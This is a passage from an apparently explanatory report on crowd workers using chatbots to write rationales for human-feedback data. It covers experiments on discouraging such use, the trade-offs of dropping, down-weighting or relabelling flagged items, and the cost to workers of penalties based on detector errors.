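Better prevention would leave fewer model-written rationales to find. *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work* tested this by randomly dividing 720 Prolific workers among nine versions of the summarisation task. The researchers directly asked some workers not to use ChatGPT or other AI, and warned them that they would be monitored. They made the request indirectly to others, by asking them to use their own words. They also showed some workers the abstract as an image, and disabled copying and pasting for others. The table gives the researchers' classifier's estimates of the share of summaries that were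 model-written.

| Request | No obstacle | Text as an image | Copy and paste disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.6% | 21.5% | 24.1% |
| Indirect | 28.5% | 19.8% | 19.3% |
| Direct | 24.0% | 15.9% | 15.8% |

A direct request combined with an obstacle cut the estimate by over 40%, from 27.6% to 15.9%. The indirect request had no significant effect by this measure. Each version had only about 80 workers, so small differences between them may be chance, but self-reports and the strict behavioural signs also showed a reduction overall. If the classifier had the same false positive rate in every version, both estimates would include false alarms, and the true relative reduction would be larger.

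These measures have drawbacks. Workers who received the direct request kept 5.8% fewer of the abstracts' essential keywords. Disabling paste removes one of the better signs of model use, although a developer can still log attempts to paste, as *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* suggests. Current chatbots can also read images, so showing text as a picture is probably less of an obstacle than it was in 2023.

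Xu and Malkin had mixed results when they tried to stop participants from using models. When they disabled pasting for 51 Mechanical Turk participants, at least 27.5% still seemed to have used a model, compared with 83.7% in the ordinary version, though they had to use different criteria for the two versions. But 29.4% gave useless answers, such as "yes" to an open question, and 13.7% sent no keystroke data, possibly because they had tampered with the page. On Prolific, suspected use fell from 8% to zero when participants were asked to agree to work without AI, but with 50 people in each version, the difference was not statistically significant.

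For preference data, the developer would have to check that a rule against using chatbots doesn't lead people to write shorter reasons for their choices or choose more carelessly. Asking people not to use chatbots takes almost no effort to test.

### What to do with flagged rationales

In the first case, the developer has 1,142 flagged rationales, 742 of them model-written. The table compares several ways of handling them.

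| Action | Effect on the 400 honest rationales | Model-written share afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | None | 20.0% |
| Drop all flagged items | All lost | 14.2% |
| Give flagged items a weight of 0.35 | 65% of their weight lost | 16.4% |
| Have other labellers redo them, 20% with a model | All replaced | 14.9% |
| Have supervised labellers redo them | All replaced | 12.6% |

Dropping suspect data is the simplest option. In the survey by Velutharambath and colleagues, 57% of the researchers who had observed model use had done this. In the table, the only loss is 400 honest rationales, but these won't be a random sample of honest work. Suppose experts wrote 10% of the honest rationales, and the detector flags 23% of theirs and 3% of everyone else's. The overall FPR is still 5%, but the developer loses almost a quarter of the experts' work. A reward model trained on the remaining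 data would learn less from the experts, whose judgment cost the most.

Other filters would remove different people, such as those with unusual habits if the filter looks for answers far from the human median, or those with unusual opinions if it favours agreement. The cleaned dataset could then look more consistent but represent human preferences less well, which is a harm that cleaning was supposed to prevent.

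Down-weighting means a flagged item counts for less in training. The weight of 0.35 is the probability that a flagged rationale is human when the true share of model-written rationales is 20%. At a true share of 5% the weight would be 0.72, so the developer should estimate the share first. Down-weighting keeps some influence for honest labellers with predictable styles, but also for chatbots.

Relabelling the flagged examples keeps prompts and subjects that would become scarcer if the examples were dropped. But the developer has to pay for 1,142 new rationales, and relabelling achieves little more than dropping if the new labellers work in the same conditions as the old ones. The developer might do better to pay for fewer rationales, written under supervision.

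If a labeller may have used a chatbot to polish their own reasons, the developer could exclude the rationale in that preference record from training and keep the preference label. But if the chatbot also chose the label, this would keep the more harmful part in the training data. Where several people judged the same items, the methods for rating-only data can provide some evidence about whether the chatbot chose the label.

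An audit can show which of these situations is more common. The developer checks a random sample of flagged rationales and another of unflagged ones against pasting logs, timing and the labellers' other work. Without the unflagged sample, the audit would reveal the false alarms but not the 1,258 misses, which are most of the problem in the first case.

The developer can also ask the labeller whether they used a chatbot. An admission is useful, especially if the labeller explains whether the chatbot corrected grammar, translated or made the choice. A denial is weak evidence. Most of the workers in the prevention experiment who showed strict signs of model use didn't admit it, even though the researchers had promised that answering honestly wouldn't affect their pay. All 150 of Xu and Malkin's Prolific participants denied using a model. People might be more forthcoming if the project allowed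 some uses and asked about them with every submission.

Penalizing a worker requires stronger evidence than any of these choices about data. Dropping an honest rationale wastes a little money, but withholding pay from its writer or dismissing them harms someone who did the work. Among the 44 researchers, 39% had rejected submissions, 39% had blocked workers, and 16% had withheld payment. Few of them used automated detectors, and the survey doesn't show how often their suspicions were right. With a precision of 28%, a developer who penalized people for a single flag would be wrong in nearly three out of four cases.

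Velutharambath and colleagues recommend reporting any filter and comparing results before and after applying it. For feedback data, a developer could train one reward model on all the data and another without the flagged rationales, then test both on labels that people produced under supervision. If the second model does worse, the filter probably removed useful human work. If they perform equally well, contamination might be harmless, or the filter, with a true positive rate of 37.1%, might have missed too much of it to make a difference.
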